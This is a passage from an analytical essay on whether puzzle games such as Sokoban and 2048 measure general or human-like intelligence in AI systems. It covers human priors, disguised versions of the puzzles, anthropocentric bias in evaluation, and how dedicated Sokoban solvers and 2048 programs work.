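| Timing and coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Learning hidden rules | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |

The order is plausible, but three or four games are too few to establish it. The evidence on memory is even weaker, because no game was mainly about memory and the average demand for it was 0.2 on the five-point scale. The finding therefore depends on a few games that needed memory along with other abilities.

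The models choose keys a second at a time, but slow reactions cannot be the main reason they fail. Their scores hardly changed when the researchers looked only at games where timing matters little. These included the puzzles and turn-based games, so the result is relevant to Sokoban and 2048.

Misreading the puzzle remains a possible explanation for a model's failures. In a game based on *Water Sort*, the player pours coloured liquids between tubes until each tube holds a single colour. GPT-5.2 kept attempting a pour that the rules forbid, while people who made the same mistake soon stopped. Misreading may explain this apparent failure to learn, because the researchers also saw the model describe a half-full tube as empty, and such an error could lead a player to repeat a bad pour however well it plans.

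### Later results

Ying and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the ten games they had made public. It scored 12.5% of the human median, compared with 5.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the original harness. Both the model and the harness changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain, and the uncertainty is large with only ten games.

Results on other games suggest that some of the weaknesses have shrunk. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) consists of 70 small text games that hide their rules and goals. Two of the AI GameStore researchers, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, also worked on it. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games in the summer of 2026. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when the researchers told it the rules. It could evidently plan with known rules, at least in games this small,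 but had trouble discovering them. At least one person beat each game at the first attempt, but that reflects the best of a group of keen puzzlers, so it doesn't tell us what a typical person would score.

Two minutes is also very short for a test of learning. The standard that Togelius and colleagues proposed would allow perhaps tens of hours for a new game, according to NYU Tandon. Epoch AI, a research group, came closer to this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game that takes people two to four hours to play through. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played it up to 30 times each, took notes, and hardly improved. By the time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI was reporting that the leading models scored above the human median on average and occasionally as well as the best people.

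Chollet's distinction between skill and learning efficiency still applies, because the score comes from the last playthroughs in a series, after several rounds of practice. A model could score well because it learned from the earlier rounds or because it was already good in the first. Only a comparison of its early and late rounds would show how efficiently it learns.

Training on games also makes scores harder to interpret. In *Game2Player* (2026), small models trained on recorded play from a large collection of games gained more than 20 percentage points on GameWorld, which shares no games with that collection. Under Chollet's formula, this training counts among the priors that a model brings to a new game. If developers train widely on games that people enjoy, scores on AI GameStore should rise even if the models learn no more efficiently than before.

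### Whether popular games condense the skills that life requires

Ying and colleagues' argument depends on why people make games, as well as on how varied the games are. They say people invent games and pass them on to prepare themselves for life, so all human games together form a distilled library of the skills needed in the human world. If so, a machine that mastered all these games would have shown that it can do most of what human intelligence is for.

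The claim has some support. Young animals of many species play, often in ways that resemble hunting or fighting. People have played Chess and Go for many centuries, which suggests that these games exercise something people value. Games also simplify real situations, which makes them convenient for testing. A war game, for example, can pose a problem of supply and timing without moving any troops.

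But people keep a game because they enjoy it, and enjoyment is a poor guide to usefulness. Much of what an adult has to do well is dull or slow, such as checking an invoice or nursing a sick relative for a year. Game designers leave most of this out or replace it with something that gives a reward every few seconds. Some games, such as slot machines, are popular mainly because they hand out rewards cleverly, and playing them teaches no useful skill. The claim is more convincing for games that have lasted for generations than for those now on the App Store charts.

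The sample of 100 games is narrower than the claim in other ways. Ying and colleagues mention strategy in multi-party conflicts and the social side of role-playing games to show that games cover life. But their filters removed games that take longer than a few minutes, and only one of the remaining games is mainly about social reasoning. The sample mostly covers casual keyboard play, and they acknowledge that narrative games, simulations, real-time strategy and quizzes are under-represented.

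Enjoyment probably selects for human strengths as well. People abandon games that are hopeless for them, so a four-dimensional maze never becomes popular, however simple it might be for a differently built mind. They also get bored with games that are too easy, as most adults do with noughts and crosses. The games that stay popular are difficult but manageable for people, and another kind of mind would find different games so.

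Some popular games rely on human weaknesses. A card game in which players must remember the positions of face-down pairs is fun because human memory is bad at it, yet it is trivial for a computer. The size of the bias is therefore an open question, but researchers could investigate it using the ratings that Ying and colleagues' players gave for how much fun each game was. If models did relatively worse on the games that people enjoyed more, even among games of similar difficulty, that would be evidence that enjoyment favours human strengths.

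### Where this view parts from the human-specific one

Someone who wants a test of human-like intelligence can accept nearly all of these points. If popular games favour abilities that people have, a machine that does well at them resembles people in the relevant respect. Defenders of this view therefore accept the weak form of the claim about human-specific skills, that scores depend partly on them, but deny that this is a fault. They can compare the games to a driving test, which isn't flawed because it favours people who can see.

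They would reject the strong claim that only such skills affect the score. Dora and Emil see the same boxes in the same way, yet one of them learns from far fewer levels. Some of the skills involved are also not unique to humans. Chollet notes in a footnote that people share most of core knowledge with other species, so a test that required only core knowledge would favour a family of related animals more than it favoured humans in particular.

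Given this concession, a system that fails such a test has failed to show human-like intelligence, but it may still be good at learning other kinds of problems. Chollet kept this qualification when he described ARC as a measure of a "human-like form" of intelligence, but others drop it. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and describes its tests as the only ones that measure progress towards general intelligence. The interviewee in Scientific American offered an alternative definition, that AGI arrives when nobody can find a problem that people can solve and AI cannot.

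That alternative is a useful practical check, but it works in only one direction. If we applied it to people, they would lack general intelligence for as long as anyone could find a problem that AI solves and they do not, and such problems are easy to find. Few would accept that conclusion, so we should also hesitate to say that a machine lacks general intelligence because it fails at some games that people find easy.

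Whether human-like intelligence is the right thing to measure depends on what the score is for. An employer who wants an assistant for work that people now do has good reason to use human problems, and their bias toward human skills does little harm. The same problems are less suitable for a researcher who wants to know how well a crow or a program can reason, because that bias may hide the ability being studied.

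## The view that they reward skills particular to humans

If human bias in a puzzle game can hide the ability a researcher wants to study, then a low score from a non-human player is hard to interpret. The case for saying that the games reward being human has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People design puzzle games for other people to play.
2. Playing the games well draws on priors and ways of seeing that people already have.
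3. An equally capable mind without those priors and ways of seeing would score lower.
4. Therefore, a gap in scores between people and another kind of mind mixes a difference in general ability with a difference in likeness to humans.

This conclusion is the weak form of the claim, that scores depend partly on human-specific skills. The strong form, that scores depend only on those skills, needs the further premise that general ability has no remaining effect on scores once we account for those skills.

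### The same puzzle in different clothes

People designed Sokoban and 2048 for people. The best reply is that a puzzle's origin doesn't determine what it takes to solve it. People also invented chess, and programs now beat the best human players. A Sokoban level is a set of positions connected by moves. The designer chose a picture of it that suits people, but the underlying structure might suit other minds just as well.

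Psychologists have tested how much a puzzle's presentation matters by giving people the same puzzle in different forms. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) discusses versions with three monsters holding globes. In one, the monsters pass the globes to each other, and in another they change the globes' sizes. All the versions have the same positions and the same moves between them as the three-disk puzzle, yet people took about twice as long when the monsters changed the globes' sizes as when they passed them. Across a wider range of versions, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs.

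The difference came mainly from checking whether a move was legal. The player can see the answer with disks on pegs, but with the size-changing monsters has to imagine a globe at its new size and compare it with a globe that another monster is holding. People spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they finished in about a minute, whichever version they had. Kotovsky and Kushmerick explained this pattern with a computer model that could hold only about five items in memory at once. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved the size-changing version in half the time when they could manipulate it on a screen instead of using pencil and paper.

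A good picture makes up for people's limited memory. A Sokoban player, for example, can look at the boxes on the screen instead of remembering where they are. A program that stores thousands of positions exactly has little need for this help.

### How much people rely on familiar appearances

The most direct evidence that people draw on priors comes from Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same layout and shortest route to the door. A new group of 120 people played each version. The players knew they had to finish quickly using the arrow keys but were not told the goal.

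| Version of the game | Average time, minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Appearances mislead, e.g. spikes look like ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
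| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes may be too low if the people who struggled most left.

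Players did worse when they could not pick out objects, or could not assume that similar things behave alike, than when they could not recognise a key. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire such knowledge in roughly the order of its importance. They have a basic idea of objects by about two months but recognise particular objects quickly and accurately only at around 18 to 24 months. Other species share much of this core knowledge, so it is doubtful that the most useful priors are specific to humans.

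Priors can also lower a person's score. In another game, a robot and a princess stood in a space with hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

The experiment strongly supports the premise that people use priors, but its elevenfold slowdown is a poor estimate of the effect in Sokoban or 2048. Dubey's players had to discover the rules, and much of what the new appearances hid was evidence about those rules. Someone who has read that boxes can be pushed but not pulled doesn't need to infer it from the picture. The result applies more directly to tests in which players must discover the rules, such as DiG-bench.

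### Sokoban and 2048 in disguise

Even with the rules explained, Sokoban relies on three familiar ideas. Boxes and walls are solid, a push moves a thing away from the person pushing, and the keeper has a body that must walk round to the correct side. A tester can remove all three by describing the game with letters:

```
Lines:  K Q M D    R F J W    K R    Q F    M J    D W

Blue starts on J and green on M. Get green onto Q.
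Blue moves to a neighbouring letter on any line. If green is
there, green moves one letter further along the same line.
If there is no further letter, blue cannot make that move.
```

This is the small Sokoban level shown earlier, with blue as the keeper and green as the box. The solution is W, D, M. If blue goes F, Q, M instead, green ends up on D and can never leave, because D is at the end of both its lines and blue has nowhere to push from. Most people quickly see that a box in a corner is stuck, but in this version they have to work it out. For a search program that stores a level as a list of squares and their neighbours, the task is the same in both versions.

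2048 relies on numerals, doubling and the idea of tiles sliding until something stops them. The arithmetic is easy to disguise with letters. If A stands for 2, B for 4 and so on, two As make a B, and the player is trying to make a K. A row containing A, A, B becomes B, B when it slides to the left. People would probably play this version almost as well, because they only need to know which tiles match and which letter comes next.

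Disguising the sliding would hurt human players more than disguising the arithmetic. A tester could replace the board with sixteen named cells and eight lists, one for each row and column, so that every move closes the gaps in four lists. The player could no longer see a small tile trapped between large ones. If this is right, 2048 depends more on people's ability to read a layout than on their arithmetic.

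Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tried a disguise of this sort on language models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They gave the models 45 new Sokoban levels in a formal planning language, which lists the objects and possible actions instead of drawing a map. In a disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string. DeepSeek-R1 went from 10 solved levels to none, and GPT-5 from 15 to 7, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro went only from 15 to 14. The names made no difference to the results of three conventional planning programs, which solved 17, 21 and 22 levels.

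The weaker models evidently relied on what words like "push" mean to people. Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on these meanings much less, but it often recognised Sokoban from the structure of the rules even when the names were random. Recognition cannot explain all of its success, because in four other kinds of planning problem, which it never recognised, it solved 141 tasks with ordinary names and 134 with random ones.

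Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, tried milder changes. They started the tiles in 2048 at 3 instead of 2, which raised the target to 3072. Each tile is then worth 1.5 times as much, so the same moves earn 1.5 times the score. GPT-5 scored 4,040 in the ordinary game, equivalent to 6,060 in the altered one, where it scored 6,962. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored 4,663 in the ordinary game, equivalent to about 6,994, but only 4,210 in the altered one. Doubao may have relied on familiar powers of two, although scores in 2048 vary a lot from game to game.

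Yu and colleagues also changed the symbols on the Sokoban map. GPT-5 put 1.94 boxes per level in place with the new symbols, compared with 1.89 before. The new symbols did little to disguise the game, though, because they used B for a box and P for the player, which are clearer to a reader of English than the usual $ and @.

### Players that lack human priors

The premise that an equally capable mind would score lower is harder to test, because researchers first need such a mind. Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program that received extra rewards for curiosity on a smaller version of their game. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it, or about 6,500 when the researchers hid the meaning of the objects. The program needed about 4 million in both cases.

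In further versions of the small game, the program did no worse when the researchers hid the objects' meaning, mixed the objects with decoys, or made empty space look solid. But it needed nearly twice as much practice when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attributed this to the program's convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image in similar ways. The program therefore did have a prior, which its engineers had built in.

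People kept a large advantage over the program when the familiar pictures were gone, although the figures seem to show that human priors make an enormous difference. The program needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people did in the original small game and about 600 times as many in the disguised one. People's remaining advantage may come from priors that the new pictures left intact, such as the expectation that things fall and that a game has a goal. It may also come from a better general ability to learn. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and nobody had shown that the program was otherwise as capable as a person.

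The best reply to the premise is that a player can learn the skills it lacks. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on six games, including Sokoban and 2048. The networks received only the symbols on the board, with no language or explanation of the rules, and learned by trial and error. The researchers then trained a small language model on records of the networks' play. The language model's score on Sokoban levels with two boxes rose from 0 to 0.45 before it had any practice of its own.

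Players can therefore learn these games without human priors, but having them greatly reduces the practice needed. The view that the games reward human-specific skills is strongest when the tester allows little practice and weakest when practice is unlimited. Chollet advises limiting practice, but a limit makes a player's initial priors matter more. His formula would correct for this if anyone could measure the priors.

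AI systems may also have human priors. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model, a model trained on images as well as text, picks out useful moments from a learning program's practice for the program to revisit. The researchers changed only the pictures given to the vision-language model, for example by showing keys as lava. The learning program's own view stayed the same, but it learned more slowly and succeeded less often. The vision-language model had apparently relied on appearances much as Dubey's players did. Such models learn from pictures and descriptions that people made, so a game that rewards human priors may give these models an advantage too.

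### When a simple rule helps people more than machines

In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared people and programs without changing how the game looked. The player sees a grid of 49 tiles, all covered except one red tile. Clicking a tile reveals whether it is red or blue, and the aim is to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible.

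The researchers first made boards from eight simple rules. On some boards, for example, the red tiles formed a rectangle or a pyramid, and on others they formed a symmetrical pattern or a shape and its copy. They then made a matching set of boards for each rule in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to guess a hidden tile from the other 48.
2. They filled a new board with random colours.
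3. They went through the board 20 times, hiding each tile in turn and recolouring it according to the network's estimate of how likely it was to be red.

The resulting boards had nearly the same balance of colours and the same tendency for neighbouring tiles to match, but the researchers made them without using the rule. A matching board for the rectangle rule might contain a red clump with a ragged edge.

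Fifty people played each of the 16 sets without prior training, 800 people in total. The main program was a neural network that practised on two million boards for each set. People did better on the boards made by rules than on the matching boards, while the programs did better on the matching boards. People beat the programs on seven of the eight rules and lost to them on seven of the eight matching sets, but the programs' average lead across all the matching sets was too small to be statistically reliable. Three other network designs also did better overall on the matching boards.

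A tester who used only the boards made by rules would conclude that people were better at this game, while one who used only the matching boards would see no clear difference, or a small lead for the programs. The choice of puzzles can therefore affect the ranking even when the rules of play and the picture stay the same. Sokoban levels designed by people may have a similar effect, since designers like regular shapes and neat ideas. Comparing such levels with statistically matched ones would test this.

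But a preference for simple rules may be a strength of any good reasoner. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives more weight to environments with short descriptions, so a player that looks for short descriptions would do well by it. The matching boards had no simple rule for such a player to find. On this reading, Kumar and colleagues found a general ability that people had and the programs mostly lacked.

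The exceptions make this reading less certain. Symmetry is one of the simplest rules to describe, but people did no better on symmetrical boards than on the matching ones. The program did better with the rule than without it for rectangles and crosses. People seem to prefer certain simple rules, perhaps because those patterns are easy to see. The programs were also small networks trained for this one game, so we can't infer from their results how a current language model would do.

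### Human-like perception in ARC puzzles

Critics have made the same argument about ARC, whose coloured grids Chollet intended as a test of reasoning with few priors. In 2025, the two designers of Starburst, a text-based reasoning game, argued that ARC puzzles depend heavily on human-like perception and so make models look worse than they are. Some puzzles also depend on conventions, such as reading a key at the edge of a grid from left to right. The designers suspected that the second version, ARC-AGI-2, had made the problem worse by concentrating on puzzles that AI found hard and people found easy. Choosing puzzles this way picks out differences in perception as well as any missing reasoning skills.

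*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also argues that people automatically group shapes that are close together or look alike, using a large part of the cortex. A person therefore sees objects in an ARC grid before starting to think about it, while a model that receives the grid as rows of numbers has to find the objects first.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separated describing ARC-style puzzles from reasoning about them. In one set of 38 errors, 32 came from misperceiving a grid and 6 from faulty reasoning. Reducing the perceptual problems led to large gains, so a large part of the gap between people and AI on these puzzles was not in reasoning.

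ARC Prize's best reply is that a test needs a reference point, and people are the obvious one. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence". This is a good reason to start with people, but a weaker reason to treat every feature of human problem solving as part of general intelligence, because a single example cannot show which of its features are essential. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes the puzzles as requiring "human-like thinking", which a machine could lack while reasoning well in some other way.

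AI systems have since overcome much of the difficulty. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with a different harness, according to EconoTimes (2026). The need for human-like perception was evidently not a permanent barrier. The criticism of the earlier scores could still be right, since better perception may account for part of the improvement.

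Starburst shows how hard it is to design a test with no human reference point. The player reads observations of the sky in an invented universe and tries to work out its laws of physics. Better instruments become available over time, and solving the game earlier earns a better score. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it only after receiving a complete map of the objects, while two people had solved it with much less information. The game does not depend on reading a picture, but its designers had complete results from only three people, who took between 12 and 48 hours. The designers also took it as a good sign that the scores matched their own impressions of who was intelligent, and those impressions may have a human bias.

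### Two ways to underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish two mistakes people make when they judge AI systems by human standards. Both concern the difference between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, what it can do under ideal conditions. Performance can be a poor guide to competence, as when a student does well on a test by cheating or a competent student does badly because of nerves.

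The first mistake, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a system that fails a test always lacks the ability the test is meant to measure, when something else may have caused the failure. One of their examples is letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models did as well as people or better, but they did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

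A language model that loses track of the columns in a Sokoban map may fail for a similar reason. The harness can also lower a model's score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), much of the gain came from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning.

A model's defenders can blame any failure on an outside obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf treat such explanations as questions for experiments. If the tester removes the suspected obstacle and the score rises, the obstacle was part of the problem. The tester could, for example, give a model playing Sokoban the coordinates of every box. But an obstacle is not always clearly separate from the ability being tested. Planning in a warehouse includes keeping track of where things are, so a model that cannot do this, for whatever reason, is a worse planner there.

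The second mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a machine's success because its method is not the human one. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a program with a general method for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, but a program that only looks up memorised sums cannot, because it fails on new ones. By this standard, breadth-first search is competent at small Sokoban levels, since it works on new ones without change. Its competence is narrower than a person's, because the search soon becomes impractical as levels grow.

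Someone who makes both mistakes will count a machine's failures against it and ignore its successes. Human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so a critic could object that it has to be the standard. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start there, but they deny that a machine must resemble people to have an ability. They expect the list of abilities to change as researchers learn how the machines work.

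### Whether anything general remains

The evidence so far supports the weak claim that human priors and perception affect scores, sometimes by a large amount, but several of the same experiments count against the strong claim.

The planning programs that Corrêa and colleagues tested don't use vision or any knowledge of what a box is, yet the best of them solved 22 of the 45 Sokoban levels. The same programs solved problems about delivering packages and controlling lifts. Sokoban therefore involves finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, as do tasks that look nothing like a warehouse puzzle. A player can do fairly well through this kind of planning alone. Dubey and colleagues found that people could still finish the game in their study with all the visual clues hidden, though many said they could do so only by memorising it.

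Human-specific skills also cannot easily explain differences between people who all have them. In ARC Prize's tests of ARC-AGI-2, people solved an average of about 66% of the puzzles they attempted. If the puzzles required only the perception that nearly everyone shares, people should have failed far fewer of them. But a defender of the strong claim can answer that some people are better at these skills, just as some have better eyesight. To reject that answer, researchers need to know whether people who do well at puzzle games also do well at unrelated problems.

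To estimate how much of a particular gap is human-specific, a tester could give people and a model both ordinary and disguised Sokoban levels. Suppose that people solve 16 of 20 ordinary levels and 9 of 20 disguised ones, while the model solves 10 and 9. The six-level gap disappears in the disguised version, which suggests that the presentation caused it. If the model solved only 3 disguised levels, a six-level gap would remain, and the presentation would not explain it. However, the monster puzzles suggest that an unfamiliar description overloads people's memory, so the disguised version may handicap people, not just remove their advantage.

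## The view that each game measures only skill at that game

Disguised levels can show how much of a Sokoban score comes from human priors, but the rest may be skill at Sokoban rather than a general ability. Supporters of this view point to programs that play one game extremely well and can do nothing else. They argue that if a high score requires neither general intelligence nor a human-like mind, it is not evidence of either.

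The simplest such program is a table. In *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3*, Kaneko and Yamashita (2025) worked out the best move in each of the 1,152,817,492,752 positions that can arise when 2048 has one row fewer than usual. Sliding and merging never change the sum of the tiles, and each new tile adds 2 or 4, so they sorted the positions by their sums. They worked backwards from the largest possible sum, where the game is over, so at each stage they already knew the value of every position that could come next.

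The calculation took a few days on a personal computer, and the version of the table used for playing takes up less than 300 gigabytes. Anyone who looks up each move in it will average about 50,724 points, the highest possible average. But such a player only looks up moves, and the table is useless on the standard board.

Nobody has a table like this for standard 2048 or for large Sokoban levels, so programs need other methods there. Those methods matter to the argument because a program that plays only one game might still use a general ability to play it.

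### How a Sokoban solver works

A Sokoban solver explores sequences of moves, as breadth-first search does, but it uses facts about the game to avoid most of the work. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The first is to search over pushes instead of steps. Walking doesn't move boxes, so the solver treats two positions as the same if the boxes are in the same places and the keeper can walk from one position to the other.

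The second is to find dead squares, from which a box can never reach a storage location. The solver pulls a box backwards from each storage location to find the squares it could have come from. Any square the box never reaches is dead, and the solver ignores all pushes onto it.

The small level shown earlier has almost nothing to search once the dead squares are removed. The box and keeper have 56 possible arrangements, but the keeper can always walk round the box, so only the box's 8 possible squares matter. Pulling the box back from the storage location can take it only to its starting square. The other six squares are dead, which leaves two positions, the start and the solution.

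Larger levels also require a lower bound, a number of pushes that no solution can beat. Suppose that one box is 2 pushes from storage location A and 7 from B, while another is 3 from A and 6 from B. Sending each box to its nearest location would take 5 pushes, but they can't both end up on A. Sending the first to A and the second to B takes 8 pushes, and the reverse takes 10, so any solution needs at least 8.

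The solver first looks for a solution with 8 pushes. It abandons a sequence once the number of pushes made plus the lower bound on those still needed exceeds 8. If it finds nothing, it tries again with 10, then 12. It can skip the odd numbers because, if the floor were coloured like a chessboard, every push would move a box to a square of the other colour. A level's solutions therefore all have an even number of pushes or all have an odd number.

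Boxes can also block each other on squares that are not dead. To detect this, the solver Rolling Stone first tries to solve the level with only the box it has just pushed. If the solution runs into another box from the real position, the solver adds that box and tries again. A group of boxes that has no solution stays unsolvable wherever the other boxes are, so the solver avoids that pattern for the rest of the search.

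### From Rolling Stone to FESS

The usual test for Sokoban-solving programs is XSokoban, a set of 90 levels. Junghanns and Schaeffer (2001), in *Sokoban*, added one technique at a time to the solver Rolling Stone and counted the levels it solved with a limit of 20 million searched positions per level.

| Technique added | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from pairing boxes with storage locations | 0 |
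| Memory of positions already searched | 5 |
| Trying promising pushes first | 4 |
| Table of small arrangements in which boxes are stuck | 5 |
| Pushing a box through a tunnel as a single move | 6 |
| Pushing a box from the edge of the storage area to its place as a single move | 17 |
| Ignoring other pushes while a box is on its way to its place | 24 |
| Searching for larger groups of stuck boxes | 48 |
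| Ignoring pushes unrelated to recent ones | 50 |
| Allowing estimates that may be too high | 54 |
| Restarting with a different order of moves | 57 |

Searching ten times as many positions solved only two more levels. Most of the progress came from building knowledge of storage areas and stuck boxes into the program. That work took a doctoral student three years, with help from a professor and a summer student.

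Junghanns and Schaeffer also tried Blackbox, a general planning program that was a winner in a 1998 competition for fast planners. It took 90 seconds to solve a level with two boxes, which can be arranged in only 903 ways. Rolling Stone took under a second to solve the easiest XSokoban level, which has six boxes that can be arranged on 52 squares in more than 20 million ways. The results of Corrêa and colleagues show that general planners have improved since then.

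In 2020 Shoham and Schaeffer, in *The FESS Algorithm*, presented the first program to solve all 90 levels. It took 229 seconds in total. The program describes each position with four numbers:

- how many boxes are in place, counted in an order that will not block later ones
- how many separate regions the boxes divide the floor into
- how many passages between rooms the boxes block
- how many boxes are in areas that will soon be cut off

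The search favours positions that improve one of these numbers. It also treats a box's whole journey as one move, so a solution to the first level takes nine moves instead of 97 pushes. It uses seven small rules, called advisors, to help decide which journeys to try first.

A limit on how many positions a player may try would rule out blind search but not FESS. The program explored about 77,600 positions in detail to solve the whole set, fewer than 900 per level, and only 12 for the first. Each position took a lot of computing, because FESS listed every journey that every box could make. It needed so few positions because it used knowledge of Sokoban where it would otherwise have had to search.

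The search method behind FESS would work on other problems, but Shoham and Schaeffer say that someone has to design new features for each one, which takes most of the effort. A program can learn part of this knowledge. *Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a solver that trained on 155 simple levels and then solved 88 of the 90. Without the features its designers had chosen to guide it, it solved only 60.

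According to *XSokoban* (Meger, 2025), four published solvers could complete the XSokoban set by March 2025. But all 90 levels have their storage locations together in a corner or a single room, and solvers often use methods designed for this layout. No solver can complete a more varied collection, and there are many medium-sized levels that none can solve. A perfect score on XSokoban is therefore not even good evidence of skill at Sokoban in general, since that conclusion generalises from one style of level to others.

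### How 2048 programs work

A 2048 program can't know where the next tile will appear, so it averages over the possibilities. Suppose that sliding left scores 8 points and leaves two empty cells, A and B. The new tile is a 2 in A or a 2 in B with probability 0.45 each, or a 4 in A or a 4 in B with probability 0.05 each. If the program expects these four boards to bring a further 100, 60, 80 and 20 points, the slide is worth

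```
8 + 0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 60 + 0.05 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 85
```

The program does the same calculation for the other slides and chooses the slide with the highest result. To look further ahead, it repeats the calculation from each possible board. This method is called expectimax search.

The program also needs to estimate how many points a board will bring. Szubert and Jaśkowski (2014), in *Temporal Difference Learning of N-Tuple Networks for the Game 2048*, did this with tables of tile patterns. Each table covers a few cells, such as one row, and has a number for every combination of tiles that can appear there. In one example, the combination "empty, 2, 8, empty" has the value -2.01. The program estimates a board's value by adding up the numbers for all the patterns on it.

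All the numbers start at zero, and the program corrects them as it plays. Suppose it values a board at 1,000, then scores 16 points and reaches a board that it values at 1,024. Those add up to 1,040, so the first estimate was 40 too low, and the program slightly raises each number that went into it. It learns this way without advice from people about corners or any other part of the game.

After a million practice games, the best version reached the 2048 tile in 97.8% of its games. It looked only one move ahead and could make 330,000 moves per second. Cirulli estimated that people had won about 1% of their games, though many of the players were presumably beginners.

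Later programs used larger tables and searched further ahead. *Multi-Stage Temporal Difference Learning for 2048-like Games* (2016) added a table for combinations of large tiles. Its program used separate tables for different stages of the game and, according to *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (Guei, Chen and Wu, 2021), was the first to make a 65536 tile. A program called *2048 ai* later made that tile more often.

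| Program | Average score | Games reaching 32768 | Games reaching 65536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szubert and Jaśkowski | 100,178 | 0% | 0% |
| Guei and colleagues | 625,377 | 72% | 0.02% |
| *2048 ai* | 647,347 | 72.1% | 2.8% |

The zeros in the first row are inferred from the program's highest score in a million games, which was too low for it to have made a 32768 tile. The 72% in the second row comes from a small test and could be off by about 12 percentage points. The 0.02% comes from a larger test with a shallower search.

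Guei and colleagues' program did much better when it looked ahead. With the same tables, it reached the 32768 tile in only 30% of games when it considered just its next slide. It built those tables over 200 million practice games, which took 66 hours. At ten minutes a game, a person would need about 3,800 years of nonstop play to finish that many.

Sokoban solvers succeed mostly because of their designers' knowledge, while much of these 2048 programs' success comes from practice. Chollet distinguishes skill from learning efficiency and so discounts both sources of success, but game scores are not adjusted for either.

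### Planning inside trained networks

Some networks trained on Sokoban seem to have learned to plan, which makes them harder to dismiss. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks by reinforcement learning without giving them a search program or a description of the rules. The networks solved more levels when the researchers gave them extra time to compute before the first move. Extra time would help a player that was working out its moves, but not one that looked them up.

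Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal activity of such a network. They trained simple programs, called probes, to read two directions from this activity for each square of the level: the direction from which the keeper would next step onto the square, and the direction in which he would next push a box off it. Together, these readings showed routes that the network had not yet carried out. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different route, they could make the network follow it. This is good evidence that the network was using the routes as plans, and that the probes were not just picking up patterns that correlated with its moves.

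Comparing possible futures is useful in many tasks, but this network can do it only with keepers, boxes and walls. General intelligence requires handling a wider range of problems, so the network's ability to plan does not show that it has general intelligence.

The network's plans still count against the idea that solving Sokoban takes only tricks specific to the game. They suggest that planning is a natural way to solve it, even for a player that nobody designed to plan. To test whether the network had learned anything more general, researchers could train it on a second puzzle and see whether it learned faster than an untrained copy. If it did, some of what it had learned from Sokoban would have transferred.

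### Whether practice at one game helps with other tasks

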